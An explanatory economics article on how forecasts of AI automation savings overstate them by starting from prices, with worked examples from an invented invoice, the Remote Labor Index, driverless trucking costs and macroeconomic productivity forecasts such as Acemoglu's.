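# Mistaking prices for costs in forecasts of AI automation savings

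## What a price contains and how much of it automation can remove

Forecasts of the money that artificial intelligence (AI) will save often start from what customers now pay for a service or how much faster workers finish a task with an AI tool. Both figures are fairly easy to find, but neither is a cost. A price is what the customer pays for a good or service, while a cost is what the seller spends to produce it. Automation mostly affects one cost, the pay of the seller's own staff, so a forecaster who starts from the price has to make several deductions to estimate the saving. Skipping them can inflate the estimate several times over.

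Suppose a firm bills a customer $1,000 for a job, $400 of which pays for its own labour. If an AI system does half of that labour, the firm saves $200, less the cost of the AI and of people to check its work. A forecaster who applied the 50% to the price would report a saving of $500, which is more than the whole labour bill.

### The parts of a price

Of the other $600 on the invoice, $350 went to purchased inputs (materials, energy and services from other firms), $80 to capital (the equipment, software and buildings the firm owns) and $100 to overhead. The remaining $70 was profit.

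Overhead covers costs that belong to no single job, such as management, premises, compliance and insurance. Some of those costs are salaries. The $400 for labour on the invoice covers all salaries, including managers', so that none is counted twice, and the $100 for overhead covers only rent, insurance premiums and outside fees. "Half of the labour" therefore means half of the job's whole payroll cost. An AI that does half of the production staff's work takes over somewhat less than that.

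An AI system that drafts documents or answers calls doesn't by itself lower a firm's rent or the price of its materials. The firm may spend less on them if the system also cuts waste or lets it give up a floor of its office, but those savings don't follow from the AI taking over someone's tasks, so a forecaster needs separate evidence to count them.

Even if prices equalled costs, they would overstate what automation can save, because automation removes only some costs. Competition pushes prices down towards costs, so over the long run a price should be close to total cost. Economists call the end point normal profit, where revenue just covers all of a firm's costs, including what the owners could have earned elsewhere. But without any profit, the invented invoice would still come to $930, of which $530 goes on materials, equipment, rent and the like.

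### What an hour of work costs

An hour of labour has a wage, an employment cost and a billing rate, and forecasts can go wrong by using one where another belongs. The wage is the worker's pay. The employment cost is the wage plus the benefits and payroll taxes that the employer pays. The billing rate is what a customer pays for the hour, and it also has to cover much of the rest of the invoice.

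According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), private employers spent an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, with $32.82 going to wages and salaries and $14.07 to benefits. Benefits were 30.0% of employment cost, but about 43% of the wage. Confusing the two percentages and adding 30% to the wage gives $42.67, which understates the employment cost by more than $4 an hour.

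The amount that benefits add to the wage varies widely. In the same BLS figures, they add about 46% for full-time private workers, 25% for part-time private workers and 63% for state and local government workers. BLS's *Employee benefits cost employers $13.58 per hour for private industry workers* (2025) lists these benefits as paid leave, supplemental pay, insurance, retirement and savings, and legally required benefits. BLS will drop workers' compensation from the series starting with the December 2026 data, so later figures will be slightly lower even if employers' costs don't change.

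Under *Time-and-materials contracts*, a section of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government pays for labour at fixed hourly billing rates that include "wages, overhead, general and administrative expenses, and profit". It pays for materials separately, at their actual cost. According to the section, this type of contract gives the contractor no profit incentive to use labour efficiently.

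Suppose a firm invoices $1,000 for ten hours of work, an all-in rate of $100 an hour, and its employment cost is $40 an hour. If AI frees five of those hours and the firm stops billing for them, the customer pays $500 less, while the firm's labour cost falls by only $200. The customer saves 50%, but $300 of the $500 is a transfer from the seller, and few sellers would agree to that for long.

An hourly rate can be several times the wage it is based on. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, need hourly rates to estimate what its rules cost firms. Their memo *Updated Methodology for Calculating Occupational Hourly Rates* (2025) starts with the average wage of an accountant in the securities industry, $60.05, raises it by 2.5% to bring it up to date, and multiplies the result by 5.65 to get $348 an hour. The multiplier is the industry's revenue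 divided by its wage bill, averaged over ten years. Adding only benefits to the wage, at the average rate for private employers, would give roughly $88, though that is probably low for an industry that pays large bonuses.

SEC staff justify the 5.65 multiplier by quoting guidance from the White House budget office that a wage must be "loaded" with benefits and overhead, including office space, heating and the printer. They also assume that firms earn normal profits over the long run, so that revenue per dollar of wages approximates cost per dollar of wages. That may be a fair way to estimate the burden of a new rule, but it does not work for estimating savings. When an AI takes over an hour of an accountant's work, the firm does not save 5.65 times the accountant's hourly wage, because it still pays for the lease, the data subscriptions and the traders' bonuses. Over several years, a firm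 with fewer accountants might rent less space and so save some of the overhead too.

In the invented job, if benefits are 30% of employment cost, the firm's average wage is $28 an hour. The estimated saving from five freed hours is then $140 at the wage, $200 at the employment cost and $500 at the all-in rate. The $500 figure matches the careless forecast, but here the forecaster reaches it by multiplying hours by a rate, without looking at the price.

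### From the price to the saving

Five quantities are enough to turn a price into a saving:

saving as a share of the price = L·a·(1 − v) − k − f

The labour share, L, is the seller's own labour cost divided by the price. The automated share, a, is the fraction of that labour cost that pays for tasks the AI takes over. Retained human work, v, is the cost of reviewing, correcting and redoing the AI's output, as a fraction of the labour cost the AI took over. The running cost, k, covers computing and the AI's other recurring costs. The integration cost, f, is the one-off cost of building and fitting the system, spread over the units it handles. Both k and f are shares of the price.

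For the invoice, L is 0.40 and a is 0.5. Let v be 0.3, k be 0.02 and f be 0.03, which are also invented values. The saving is then 0.40 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.09, or 9% of the price.

| Step | Change | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the job | | $1,000 |
| Take off everything except the seller's labour | −$600 | $400 |
| Take off the labour the AI does not take over | −$200 | $200 |
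| Take off review, correction and redoing | −$60 | $140 |
| Take off the AI's running cost | −$20 | $120 |
| Take off the integration cost | −$30 | $90 |

The deduction at the top is by far the largest, and it does not depend on how good the AI is. Even a flawless, free system that did all of the labour could save no more than L, which is 40% here.

Retained work sits inside the multiplication because it grows with the amount of labour the AI takes over. The running and integration costs are subtracted at the end because the firm owes them however small the labour saving is. The result is therefore quite sensitive to checking. If v rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the saving drops from 9% to 5%, and at 0.75 it is zero. Automation can also lose money on a job with little labour in it. With L at 0.10 and everything else unchanged, the identity gives −1.5%. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence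 on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, allow for the same possibility across whole industries, where producers may have to charge more if AI needs costly engineers, equipment and energy.

The integration cost of $30 a job also depends on a guess that the $30,000 system will handle 1,000 jobs. If it handles only 500, the cost doubles to $60 a job and the saving falls from $90 to $60.

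### Two labour shares

Everything in the identity hangs on L, and there are two official ways to measure labour's share, which give very different numbers.

Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), built their data to study whether heavier AI use goes with lower prices. Their industry table breaks down gross output, which is roughly the sellers' revenue. Labour averages 31.7% of it, capital 18.8%, and purchased inputs the rest (services 25.2%, materials 21.0% and energy 3.3%). These are simple averages over 61 private industries from 1997 to 2023, so a small industry counts as much as a large one. The shares add up to 100% with no line for profit, so capital includes profit. Overhead has no line either, because managers' salaries count as labour, and rent and insurance premiums count as purchased services.

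The other measure is the labour share of value added, where value added is revenue minus purchased inputs. Since it divides the same labour cost by a smaller number, it is always at least as large as the labour share of the price. On the Highfill and Samuels averages it is about 63%. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts a measure of this kind at 53.0% for the US nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, a preliminary figure and the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947. Part of the gap must arise because the 63% figure weights industries equally and averages over 27 years.

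Using the wrong share in the identity greatly distorts the estimated saving. With the invoice's values for a, v, k and f, the saving is about 6% at the average labour share of the price, 0.32, and 17% at a share of 0.63.

The two shares differ because the seller's suppliers employ people too. When a firm buys a part or hires a cleaning company, the wages included in the price appear in the firm's accounts as part of a purchased input. The supplier's own purchased inputs include more wages, and so on along the chain. If every supplier looked like the average industry, 32 cents of each dollar of revenue would go to the seller's own workers, about 16 cents to its suppliers' workers, and about 8 cents to the workers of the suppliers' suppliers. The full series would total 63 cents, which is exactly labour's share of value added. This sum assumes that all the suppliers are domestic. BEA (2026)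 treats the national totals similarly in its production account for 1997–2024, ultimately attributing domestic inputs along the entire chain to either labour or capital.

The value-added share therefore suits questions about the whole economy, while the labour share of the price suits questions about one seller. A firm that automates its own work doesn't reduce the 31 cents that go to workers further up the supply chain. For the firm to save any of that money, its suppliers would have to automate too and then charge less.

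Outsourcing moves labour from a firm's payroll to its purchases. Between 1997 and 2024, labour input shrank in US computer and electronics manufacturing and in broadcasting and telecommunications, even as both industries grew. According to BEA, that pattern often means that an industry has moved away from hiring workers directly, possibly through outsourcing, capital investment or better efficiency. If the invented firm handed $100 of its labour to a contractor, its L would drop from 0.40 to 0.30, though the same people might still do the same work. Paying for an AI service has a similar effect on the accounts, since the firm's payroll falls and its purchases rise.

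Labour's share of gross output is only a little larger in the industries where AI has spread furthest, even though they tend to sell office work. In the quarter of industries that reported the most AI use, labour averaged 34.5% of gross output in 2022 and 2023, against 29.9% in the others. The industries that use AI most buy few materials, but services account for 32.1% of their gross output and capital for another 28.5%. If an average firm there could automate every job at no cost, it would save about a third of its price.

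### Four forms of the mistake

The simplest form of the mistake is to treat the whole price as something automation can remove. The forecaster looks up what customers spend on a service, multiplies it by the share of the work an AI can do, and reports the result. In terms of the identity, this sets L to 1 and leaves out v, k and f. For the invoice, it gives $500 when the correct answer is $90. A customer who drops the seller and has an AI do the job in-house does stop paying the full $1,000, but now has to buy the materials, check the output and carry the risk of errors, all of which the price used to cover.

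The second form of the mistake is to treat time saved as cost saved. Suppose the AI only halves the time that staff spend on the tasks it helps with, and those tasks make up half of the firm's labour. This frees $100 of labour, or 10% of the price, and running and integration costs reduce the saving to 5%. The firm gets even that saving only if it pays for fewer hours or fills the freed hours with work it can sell. A salaried employee who finishes at three instead of five costs the same. Forecasters need to convert time savings into cost savings before adding them up across a country, and *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses average cost savings per task for that purpose.

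The third form of the mistake is to treat the AI's list price as the full cost of the work it does. The invented system costs $20 a job to run and replaces $200 of labour, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that it is ten times cheaper than staff. But the firm also spends $60 on review and correction and $30 on each job's share of the integration cost, so the AI-done work costs $110 in total. This makes those tasks 45% cheaper and the whole job 9% cheaper.

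Treating the bare wage as the full cost of a worker has the opposite effect and makes savings look too small. This mistake is easy to make because the standard US source for pay by occupation, a BLS survey, counts only straight-time pay. As SEC staff note, it leaves out overtime premiums and bonuses, and it also omits benefits. A forecaster using wages would count $280 of labour on the invoice instead of $400 and estimate a saving of $48, little more than half the true $90.

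These errors can also cancel out. A forecast that uses the bare wage and omits review gives 0.28 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 9%, which is the correct saving. This happens only because benefits are 30% of employment cost and review happens to take 30% of the labour the AI took over. If review took half of that labour, the true saving would be 5%, but the forecast would still be 9%.

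## Forecasts that start from what customers pay

When forecasters use a price, it is usually because that is the number on record, such as a freelancer's fee, an industry's revenue or a company's budget for customer service. How well the price predicts savings depends on who saves the money and what else the price covers.

### Jobs priced at a freelancer's fee

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI agents, systems that work on their own, can complete whole freelance projects such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. After filtering and adding a few dozen projects from elsewhere, they had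 240. They left out physical work, work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, and work whose results take time to show.

Each project has a brief, input files and the finished work of a professional, who also reported the hours worked and the fee. The average project took 28.9 hours and had a fee of $632.60, but the median fee was $200 and the largest was over $10,000. The fees are not adjusted for inflation.

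Three people score each agent by comparing its work with the professional's and deciding whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority finds the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. In the first round, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. The other five agents, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 0.8% and 2.1%.

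The results were even lower in dollars. Manus's six projects had fees totaling $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 for the whole set, so it succeeded mostly on small jobs. Mazeika and colleagues call the $143,991 the "profit" from completing every project, but it is revenue, because it leaves out the cost of running the agent.

By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that figure, along with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for the best score, but the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page also has 15.8%. Some of the gain probably comes from a better set-up. The agents now have up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticises their work. Their budget is $50 per project by default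 and $150 for Fable 5, up from $30 in the original runs.

The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. In a benchmark that counts dollars, each project wrongly accepted adds its full fee to the apparent savings.

### What autoflation counts

Mazeika and colleagues turn these results into a saving with a measure they call autoflation, the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of getting the whole set of projects done. For each project they take either the freelancer's fee or the cost of the cheapest successful AI run, whichever is lower. If no AI succeeds, the fee stands. Then

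autoflation = 1 − (sum of these lower amounts) / (sum of the fees)

The "cost" of the human work in the autoflation formula is the fee, which is a cost to the client but the price the freelancer charges. Autoflation therefore works like a consumer price index for a fixed basket of projects and does not directly measure what sellers spend.

Scale Labs also reports a measure called Cost Savings, which can differ greatly from Autoflation. It averages the percentage saved on each project, so a small job counts as much as a large one. Suppose two projects have fees of $100 and $1,900, and an AI completes the small one for $10 and fails at the large one. Cost Savings is the average of 90% and 0%, which is 45%. Autoflation is 4.5%, because the client's total bill falls from $2,000 to $1,910.

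Neither measure includes what the client spends on failed attempts. When an agent fails, the formula counts the freelancer's fee but leaves out the cost of the agent's attempt. That would be right if clients knew beforehand which jobs the AI could do, but if they have to find out by trying, the cost of the failures can cancel the whole saving. Fable 5's 15.8% corresponds to 38 projects. At the set's average fee of about $600 (the total divided by 240, a little below the average that the paper reports), those projects are worth $22,800, or $95 for each of the 240 attempts. A client who gave every job to Fable 5 first would save money only if the average attempt cost less than $95. The Center for AI Safety set the $150 cap so that few runs would hit it, and the average cost could therefore be above or below $95.

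If the jobs Fable 5 completed successfully were as small as Manus's, which averaged $287, the break-even cost would be only $45 per attempt. That is probably too pessimistic, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates do not fall as the human working time rises. Clients would also learn which jobs not to give the AI. In the first round, agents did best at audio editing, logos and adverts, report writing and collecting data from websites.

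OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025), which Mazeika and colleagues cite, also uses freelance work to measure AI in dollars. Its full title is "SWE-Lancer: Can Frontier LLMs Earn $1 Million from Real-World Freelance Software Engineering?" The $1 million is what clients paid people for a fixed set of jobs. These prices are useful as weights, because they make a large feature count for more than a small bug fix. But a model that completes half of the jobs by value does not save clients half a million dollars, because they still have to pay for the model, its failed attempts and someone to check the code. A vendor would not earn that much either if several models could do the jobs for a few dollars each, because few clients would keep paying the old fees.

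Fees from a fixed set of jobs can also mislead in the other direction, because they leave out new kinds of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), based on research with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out a more basic limit. They expect progress on RLI and two similar benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole digital profession. Professionals spend much of their time working out what the client wants, while an RLI project starts with a finished brief.

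### Wage bills and revenue as a market

Investors often estimate a "total addressable market", the revenue a product would bring in if it won every possible customer. For AI that does people's work, they can estimate it by adding up what those people now earn. The venture capitalist Tunguz reports that where workers are scarce, AI agents already sell for 75%, 85% or even 100% of a human salary, and he expects the market for software to grow "at labor's expense".

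That may be a reasonable guide to what vendors could earn, but it is a poor guide to savings, because a vendor's revenue is the buyer's running cost, k in the saving identity. For a given amount of work, customers save less when vendors collect more.

Tunguz estimates that payroll taxes and benefits add about 36% to salary for a California employer, so an employee with a salary of $100,000 costs about $136,000. An agent priced at the full salary saves the employer $36,000, or 26%, and one priced at 75% of the salary saves $61,000, or 45%. The vendor collects that price, and the employer must also pay for checking and correcting the agent's work. If that costs 20% of the original labour cost, or $27,200, the saving from the full-price agent shrinks to less than $9,000. Tunguz argues that agents usually need less management than people and can be trained faster, which would increase the saving.

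The sums look smaller still next to a company's revenue. Tunguz puts labour at about 12% of revenue, on average, for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US-listed firms. Highfill and Samuels found a much higher share, 31.7%, across US industries, perhaps partly because large companies buy in so much of what they sell. At 12%, a company that replaced its whole staff with agents would save about 3% of revenue, before paying anyone to check the agents' work, and the vendors would collect almost 9%.

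Market totals based on service revenue overstate the saving even more. In the US industries that use AI most, payroll averages about 35% of gross output, so revenue is nearly three times payroll, even before adjusting for the share of the work AI could do.

Another method applies a percentage to everything companies spend on a business function. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), now mostly of historical interest, estimated that the technology could raise productivity in customer care by an amount worth 30% to 45% of what companies spent on it. This spending is closer to a cost than a price would be, because an in-house department doesn't charge its employer a profit. But it also covers software, premises and the prices charged by any outside call centres. If staff make up 70% of the spending, a company would have to cut the department's payroll by 43% to 64% to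 save 30% to 45% of the total, and by more once it has paid for the AI.

### The price of a mile of freight

Trucking is a good test of this kind of estimate because its costs and the forecasts for driverless trucks are both available in dollars per mile. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the US industry's nonprofit research body, collects the costs every year. ATRI (2026) puts the average cost of running a truck in 2025 at $2.336 a mile, the highest in the history of its annual report. The breakdown below uses figures from ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) and FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports*.

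| Item | Dollars per mile | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Driver wages | 0.818 | 35.0% |
| Driver benefits | 0.210 | 9.0% |
| Fuel | 0.482 | 20.6% |
| Trucks and trailers | 0.404 | 17.3% |
| Repair and maintenance | 0.215 | 9.2% |
| Insurance premiums | 0.106 | 4.5% |
| Tyres | 0.050 | 2.1% |
| Tolls | 0.043 | 1.8% |
| Permits and licences | 0.008 | 0.3% |

The driver costs $1.028 a mile, or 44% of the $2.336 total. The price customers pay includes little profit, since operating margins were below 1% at truckload and refrigerated carriers in 2025, and flatbed carriers lost money. But the price also has to cover dispatchers, other office staff and premises, which the table leaves out, so it is somewhat above $2.336 a mile and the driver's share of it is somewhat below 44%. The table also includes some labour besides the driver's, because ATRI counts mechanics' labour under repair and maintenance.

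If a free AI replaced the driver and changed nothing else, the carrier would save 44% of these costs. Goldman Sachs forecasts a smaller saving of 81 cents a mile, or 29%. It projects that in 2035 a driverless truck in the US will cost about $2.03 a mile and a human-driven truck $2.84, both excluding corporate operating expenses. If driver pay still makes up 44% of the cost by then, it would be $1.25 a mile, and about a third of that would go to whatever replaces the driver.

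Only part of those 81 cents is a saving on labour. Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* also factors in lower spending on fuel, insurance and maintenance, and notes that driverless trucks can travel more miles because they need no rest breaks. The extra miles lower the truck's cost per mile, which ATRI puts at 28 cents for an average of 85,991 miles a year. If a carrier doubled the mileage without raising its yearly payments, that would fall to 14 cents, though the truck would wear out sooner. The saving identity leaves out gains like these, so it can underestimate the saving in trucking.

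The 2035 figure also depends on a steep fall in cost. Goldman Sachs puts the driverless truck at $8.56 a mile in 2025, more than three times the $2.55 for a human-driven one. Its other forecast gives $6.15 for 2025 and $1.89 by 2030, so the two differ by more than $2 even at the starting point. Cheaper hardware can explain only a little of the drop from $8.56. Most of it has to come from something else, presumably from spreading support staff and development over far more trucks. According to Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026), an ordinary tractor costs about $200,000, and driverless computers, sensors and software add $125,000 to $150,000, which Goldman Sachs expects to fall to $35,000 to $40,000 by 2035. Over five years at today's average mileage, the extra equipment costs 29 to 35 cents a mile now and would cost 8 or 9 cents in 2035.

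The market forecasts are much larger than the savings. Goldman Sachs expects the US market for driverless trucking to reach $105 billion in 2035 and the global market $560 billion. *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?*, a McKinsey article by Kelkar, Heineke and colleagues, forecasts a market of about $600 billion in the same year. In its other forecast, Goldman Sachs describes this market as the freight that the trucks haul, so it is what shippers pay for transport, including fuel, tyres and the truck.

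The identity can be used to estimate how much of the $105 billion could be saved. The driver accounts for 44% of the price, so L·a is 0.44. The 29% saving implies that the cost of the replacement, less any savings on fuel and other items, offsets about 15 points. A 29% saving on $105 billion is $30 billion, assuming driverless freight sells at the cost of human-driven freight. If it sold at its own lower cost, the same $105 billion would pay for more miles and the saving would be about $42 billion. In both cases, more than half of the $105 billion would still be spent on moving goods.

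A forecast from inside the industry is lower still. FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds* summarizes a report that Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, commissioned from the consultancy Steer. In a scenario of fast adoption, 170,000 driverless trucks carry about 15% of the US market in 2035 and drive 33 billion miles a year. Consumers save $9 billion a year, which is about 27 cents per driverless mile and less than 1% of an industry worth more than $1 trillion. The cost of running a truck falls by 15% to 25% per mile, according to CCJ's *Going driverless would drop trucking insurance 40%*. Applied to ATRI's average cost per mile, that is a saving of 35 to 58 cents, compared with 81 cents in Goldman Sachs's forecast. Aurora has good reason to want a large number, so the gap suggests that Goldman Sachs's forecast is on the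 optimistic side.

An average saving per mile also hides differences between routes. McKinsey thinks trucks that drive themselves only between hubs are unlikely to make money for fleets on short routes. Human drivers still have to bring the freight to one hub and collect it from the other, and a short trip has few driverless miles whose savings can offset the cost of those drivers.

### When the price is the right measure

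For a buyer who stops using the seller altogether, the price is the right place to start. Someone who used to pay a designer $200 for a logo and now makes it with an AI saves the full $200, less the cost of the AI and the value of their own time. This is true regardless of how much of the fee covered the designer's time, software or profit.

RLI's figures allow a rough estimate of what a client could save. If the AI succeeds on a project at the median fee of $200 and uses the whole $50 default budget, the client saves $150 before counting the time spent checking the work. RLI's evaluators needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge a piece of work. That time costs about $9 at the average US private employment cost of $46.89 an hour, leaving a saving of $141, or 70% of the price. An ordinary client would probably take longer, because the evaluators had a professional's version to compare with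 the AI's. With a full hour of checking, the saving is $103, still about half the price. Autoflation is therefore sound in principle as a measure of what clients could save, but it leaves out their time and the failed attempts.

The price is also close to the seller's labour cost when the seller is a solo freelancer, because most of the fee is the freelancer's income and the rest pays for software and the marketplace's commission. If 85% of the fee is income, treating all of it as labour overstates the labour cost by 18%. For the firm in the invented $1,000 job, where labour is 40% of the price, the same assumption overstates it by 150%.

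The average project in RLI took 28.9 hours and paid $633, or about $22 an hour. That is less than half the average US employment cost, probably because many of the freelancers live in countries where pay is lower. A US company whose own staff did the same project would spend about $1,355 on their time. Switching to AI would save it far more than the $633 fee suggests, but only the reduction below $633 would be due to the AI, because the company could already have cut its bill to that amount by hiring the freelancer.

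A buyer saves the full price only if it can do without the seller. That is plausible for a logo, a transcript or a short report, where the buyer needs little besides the work itself. But a manufacturer that stopped paying freight carriers would have to buy its own trucks, fuel and insurance, and a driverless system would remove only the driver's part of the bill. Much professional work falls in between. A company that uses AI instead of an outside accountant saves the fee but loses someone who answers for mistakes, and it may have to pay for insurance or a second opinion to make up for that.

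## From time saved on tasks to savings across the economy

Economists who estimate AI's effect on a whole country usually start from tasks rather than prices. They ask which tasks AI could speed up, how much time it would save on each, and what share of the nation's wages goes to them. Because they use wages from the beginning, they are unlikely to confuse revenue with savings, but they can still mistake a saving on labour for a saving on all costs, or assume that a gain in speed cuts costs by the same percentage.

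### From exposure ratings to a national total

Most of these forecasts use O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had people and the AI model GPT-4 rate those tasks for exposure to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A task counted as exposed if a model, on its own or with software built around it, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering quality. The ratings don't reflect cost, so a task that needs a custom system costing millions counts as exposed just like one that a free chatbot can handle.

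The forecaster then weights the tasks by pay. Suppose a country has only office clerks, who earn 30% of all wages, and roofers, who earn 70%. If half of the clerks' work and a tenth of the roofers' work is exposed, the exposed share of the wage bill is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%.

Acemoglu puts the exposed share of the real US economy at 20%. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives 40% of labour income, even though both build on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Aghion and Bunel's 2024 forecast uses 60%, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The forecasts therefore differ by a factor of three in this share, before estimating any savings.

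The next step is to multiply by the fraction of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate, the average saving on those tasks, and labour's share of the cost. The product is a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined, including machines and buildings as well as labour.

### Hulten's theorem

The justification for all this multiplying is a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under Hulten's theorem, a small efficiency gain in one activity raises economy-wide TFP by the gain times the activity's size relative to GDP:

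% rise in TFP ≈ sum over all activities of (spending on the activity ÷ GDP) × (% fall in its cost)

If AI makes an activity that takes up 5% of GDP 1% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.05%.

In a competitive market, spending on an activity reflects what its labour and machines could have earned elsewhere, so a 1% saving frees inputs worth 1% of that spending. People then adjust, perhaps by buying more of the cheaper thing and less of something else. A forecaster can ignore this adjustment when the gain is small, because people had already divided their money so that the last dollar spent on each thing bought about the same value, and moving a few dollars adds almost nothing.

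When the gain is large, however, the activity's share of spending changes as its cost falls. For example, AI might cut the cost of an activity that starts at 10% of spending by 80%. If people need a fixed amount of the activity for everything else they do, its share drops to about 2%, and any further cut matters much less. If they buy far more of it instead, its share grows and so does the gain.

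The argument also requires prices to be close to costs. When sellers charge a large markup, spending on an activity exceeds the value of the inputs it uses, so the theorem can give an inaccurate estimate of the gain.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known forecast of this kind is Acemoglu's, published as a working paper in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. It has four inputs.

| Input | Value | Running product |
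|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of the wage bill | 20% | 20% |
| Fraction of those that would pay to automate | 23% | 4.6% |
| Labour cost saved on those tasks | 27% | 1.24% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 0.535 | 0.66% |

The 23% comes from research into which computer-vision tasks would repay the cost of a system. The 27% is the average of two early experiments, in which customer-support staff became 14% more productive and people finished writing tasks in 40% less time. A labour saving of 27% on tasks where labour is 53.5% of the cost lowers their total cost by 14.4%. Multiplying this by 4.6% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. For comparison, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a Goldman Sachs forecast from March 2023 of 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year.

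Without the labour share, the result would be 1.24%, nearly twice as much. Leaving it out is the same error, at the scale of the national economy, as applying an automation rate to the whole invoice.

The 1.24% is, however, roughly how much labour productivity, or output per hour worked, would rise once firms had also invested in more equipment and buildings to go with their more productive staff. So the same inputs should give a higher forecast for labour productivity than for TFP, and comparing the two directly makes the labour productivity forecaster look far more optimistic.

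Acemoglu considers even 0.66% too high, because the early experiments involved tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expects smaller savings on the many other tasks that depend on context and offer no objective outcome for an AI to learn from. Allowing for these smaller savings reduces the gain to 0.53%, equivalent to lowering the average labour saving from 27% to about 22%.

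The calculation does not subtract the cost of running or installing the AI. It uses those costs only to decide which tasks belong in the 23%. This omission raises the estimated savings, though probably by little compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

Some published figures differ because of small changes to the inputs. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* gives Acemoglu's forecast as 0.71%, which is the formula's result with a labour share of 0.57. Aghion and Bunel make larger changes and get 6.8% from the same formula, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. They assume that 60% of tasks are exposed, half of those are worth automating, the saving is 40% and the labour share is 0.57. Exposure contributes a factor of 3.0 to the gap, profitability 2.2 and the saving per task 1.5, while the labour share contributes hardly anything.

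### Turning a speed-up into a cost cut

If a job takes 100 minutes without AI and 20 minutes with it, the time falls by 80% and output per hour rises by 400%. Many economists would instead describe the same change by the natural logarithm ln(100/20), which is about 1.61.

| Minutes with AI, out of 100 | Cut in labour cost | Logarithm | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5% | 0.05 | 5% |
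| 73 | 27% | 0.31 | 37% |
| 36 | 64% | 1.01 | 175% |
| 20 | 80% | 1.61 | 400% |

Whether the formula uses the percentage speed-up or the percentage cost cut makes little difference when the speed-up is small, but it can change the forecast several-fold when the speed-up is large. The speed-up has no upper limit, but the cost cut can't exceed 100%.

Which number is right for a large speed-up depends on how people respond when something gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher the more readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, build their model on a standard cost formula that shows the connection. If an activity starts with a share s of all spending and its cost falls to a fraction c of its old level, then

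total cost, as a fraction of its old level = [1 − s + s·c^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0, people use everything in fixed proportions, and total cost falls by exactly s times the cost cut. As σ approaches 1, the logarithm of total cost falls by s times the logarithm in the table. When σ is 2, output per dollar rises by exactly s times the productivity gain. A forecaster who enters a raw productivity gain is therefore assuming, perhaps without knowing it, that σ is 2, meaning that the economy shifts very strongly towards the tasks AI speeds up.

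If the cost of an activity that makes up 10% of spending fell by 80%, output per dollar would rise by 8.7% with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0, 17.5% with σ at 1 and 40% with σ at 2. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, which gives 12%. They note that published estimates lie both below and above 1, so using the logarithm of the gain (σ = 1) is a defensible middle choice, and using the raw gain (σ = 2) is hard to defend.

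### Anthropic's estimates

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a forecast based on how people use AI. Its researchers sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai and had Claude estimate how long a professional would need for each task without AI and how long the user took with it. On average, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes and cost $55 in wages without AI, and Claude estimated that AI saved about 80% of the time.

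To get a national figure, the researchers matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and took the logarithm of each speed-up. They weighted it by the task's share of the occupation's time and the occupation's share of the US wage bill, and counted tasks missing from the sample as zero. They estimated that if the whole economy adopted current AI over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. They multiplied this by a labour share of 0.64 to get a TFP gain of about 1.1% a year. However, 1.8 × 0.64 is 1.15, and their more exact figure of 1.08 fits a labour share of 0.60 better.

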